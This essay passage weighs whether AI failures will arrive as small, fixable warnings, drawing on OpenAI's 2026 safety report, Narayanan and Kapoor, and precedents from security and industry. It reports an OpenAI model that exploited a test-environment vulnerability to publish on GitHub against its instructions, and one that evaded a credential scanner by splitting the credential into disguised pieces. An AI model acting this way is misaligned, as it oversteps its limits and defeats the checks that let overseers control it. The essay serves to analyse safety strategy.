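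Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest that fixing faults found in use is often not enough. In the US steamboat, meatpacking, mining and aviation industries, companies competed at the expense of safety. Customers couldn't easily judge the danger, and other people bore much of the cost of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that such races end once regulation makes companies bear these costs.

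They see the same forces in self-driving cars. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These are too few examples to prove that safety pays, but regulators were able to take away Cruise's licence, which supports Karpf's point that oversight needs legal force.

### Whether the first failures will be small

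OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of a small failure. The company tested a new model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest rules called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its test environment, then used it to publish the result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it.

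After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. It then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is the process optimists hope for. But in the same week, OpenAI disclosed the far more serious break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in occurred during a separate security test, so the repairs may not have applied there.

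The number of warnings developers get depends on the share of incidents that are too large to recover from. If the share is one in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that at least 100 smaller incidents come first. If more capable systems raise it to one in ten, the chance of at least ten smaller incidents coming first is only 35%.

The chip precedents support both sides, since the Pentium's division fault apparently did little harm but Spectre stayed hidden for two decades. Fixing a system's obvious mistakes can also make a later failure worse, because people then trust the system with more. OpenAI itself warns that failures its tests miss "may carry greater consequences" as models take on longer tasks.

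### Lessons from weaker models

OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 to study the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, but if the next generation differs from them as much as they differ from the 2023 models, his objection will also apply to research on today's models.

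The repairs AI agents devised for small models also worked on somewhat larger ones, which is encouraging, but the experiments did not include a model that could overpower its developers. Hardware also gives reason for caution, because Spectre defences written for other processors don't transfer directly to RISC-V chips, even though the attacks do.

The size of the step between models therefore matters a great deal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to increase gradually. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems improve themselves. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, Narayanan's condition may soon fail, although faster progress is not necessarily a discontinuity.

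### Faster repair

AI speeds up finding faults, but its effect on repair varies. Mozilla kept up with repairing the faults AI found in Firefox, while open-source maintainers fell behind on those Anthropic reported. Like Mozilla, AI companies repair their own product, but they usually can't trace bad behaviour to particular weights the way programmers trace a bug to lines of code.

Finding more candidate antibiotics doesn't guarantee more treatments, because companies can afford only so many trials. Similarly, AI safety researchers could produce many promising fixes and still lack the time or the right tests to find out which ones work.

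### What computer security shows

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe computer security as a success. The internet brought worms and other new kinds of attack. Defenders responded with better browsers, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for reporting bugs, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. Tools such as fuzzers already found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could use them, but defenders had better access to their own systems.

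They concede that the change was not "smooth or painless". Teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

Both sides can find support in the history of computer security. Attackers often strike before a patch exists, but most break-ins do limited damage, people can usually restore the machines, and the internet still works. This is an encouraging precedent for AI only if no single attack does damage that society can't recover from.

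The essay is also mainly about people who misuse AI. When a model attacks from inside its developer's systems, the defender may lose the advantage of better access.

OpenAI hopes to contain failures with several layers of defence, all of which would have to fail at once. It cites aerospace and nuclear power as models, and Yudkowsky and Soares draw their warnings from similar fields. But layers multiply an attacker's difficulty only if the attacker has to start over after each failure. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model learned from the failure and immediately tried to get past the same scanner again, by splitting the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoining them when the program ran.

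### The technologies that survived

Technologies that recovered are easier to study than ones that didn't. Suppose makers kept up with faults in 60 of 100 complex products and failed in the other 40. If 30 of the failed products have disappeared along with their records, repair will seem to historians to have worked in 86% of cases (60 of 70) instead of 60%.

Software, chips and antibiotics are all still in wide use, so choosing them as precedents favours the optimists. The bias is only partial, because their histories include many lasting failures, such as sulphonamide resistance in London and hospital machines that never got a patch. Asbestos and leaded petrol are a different kind of warning, because many countries restricted them only after decades of harm.

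The problem is worse for disasters that would kill everyone. Suppose a civilisation develops ten technologies, each with a 10% chance of destroying it. It has a 35% chance of surviving all ten. Anyone alive afterwards would look back on ten recoveries, just as they would if none of the technologies had been dangerous.

This effect is sometimes called the anthropic shadow. One passage in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes Amodei's strategy as relying on humanity's "history of pulling through". A commenter there doubts that the anthropic shadow is real. Even if it is, it hides only disasters that leave no observers. Disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would still be in the record, so their rarity is some evidence about larger ones, provided that technologies that could kill everyone would usually cause smaller disasters first.
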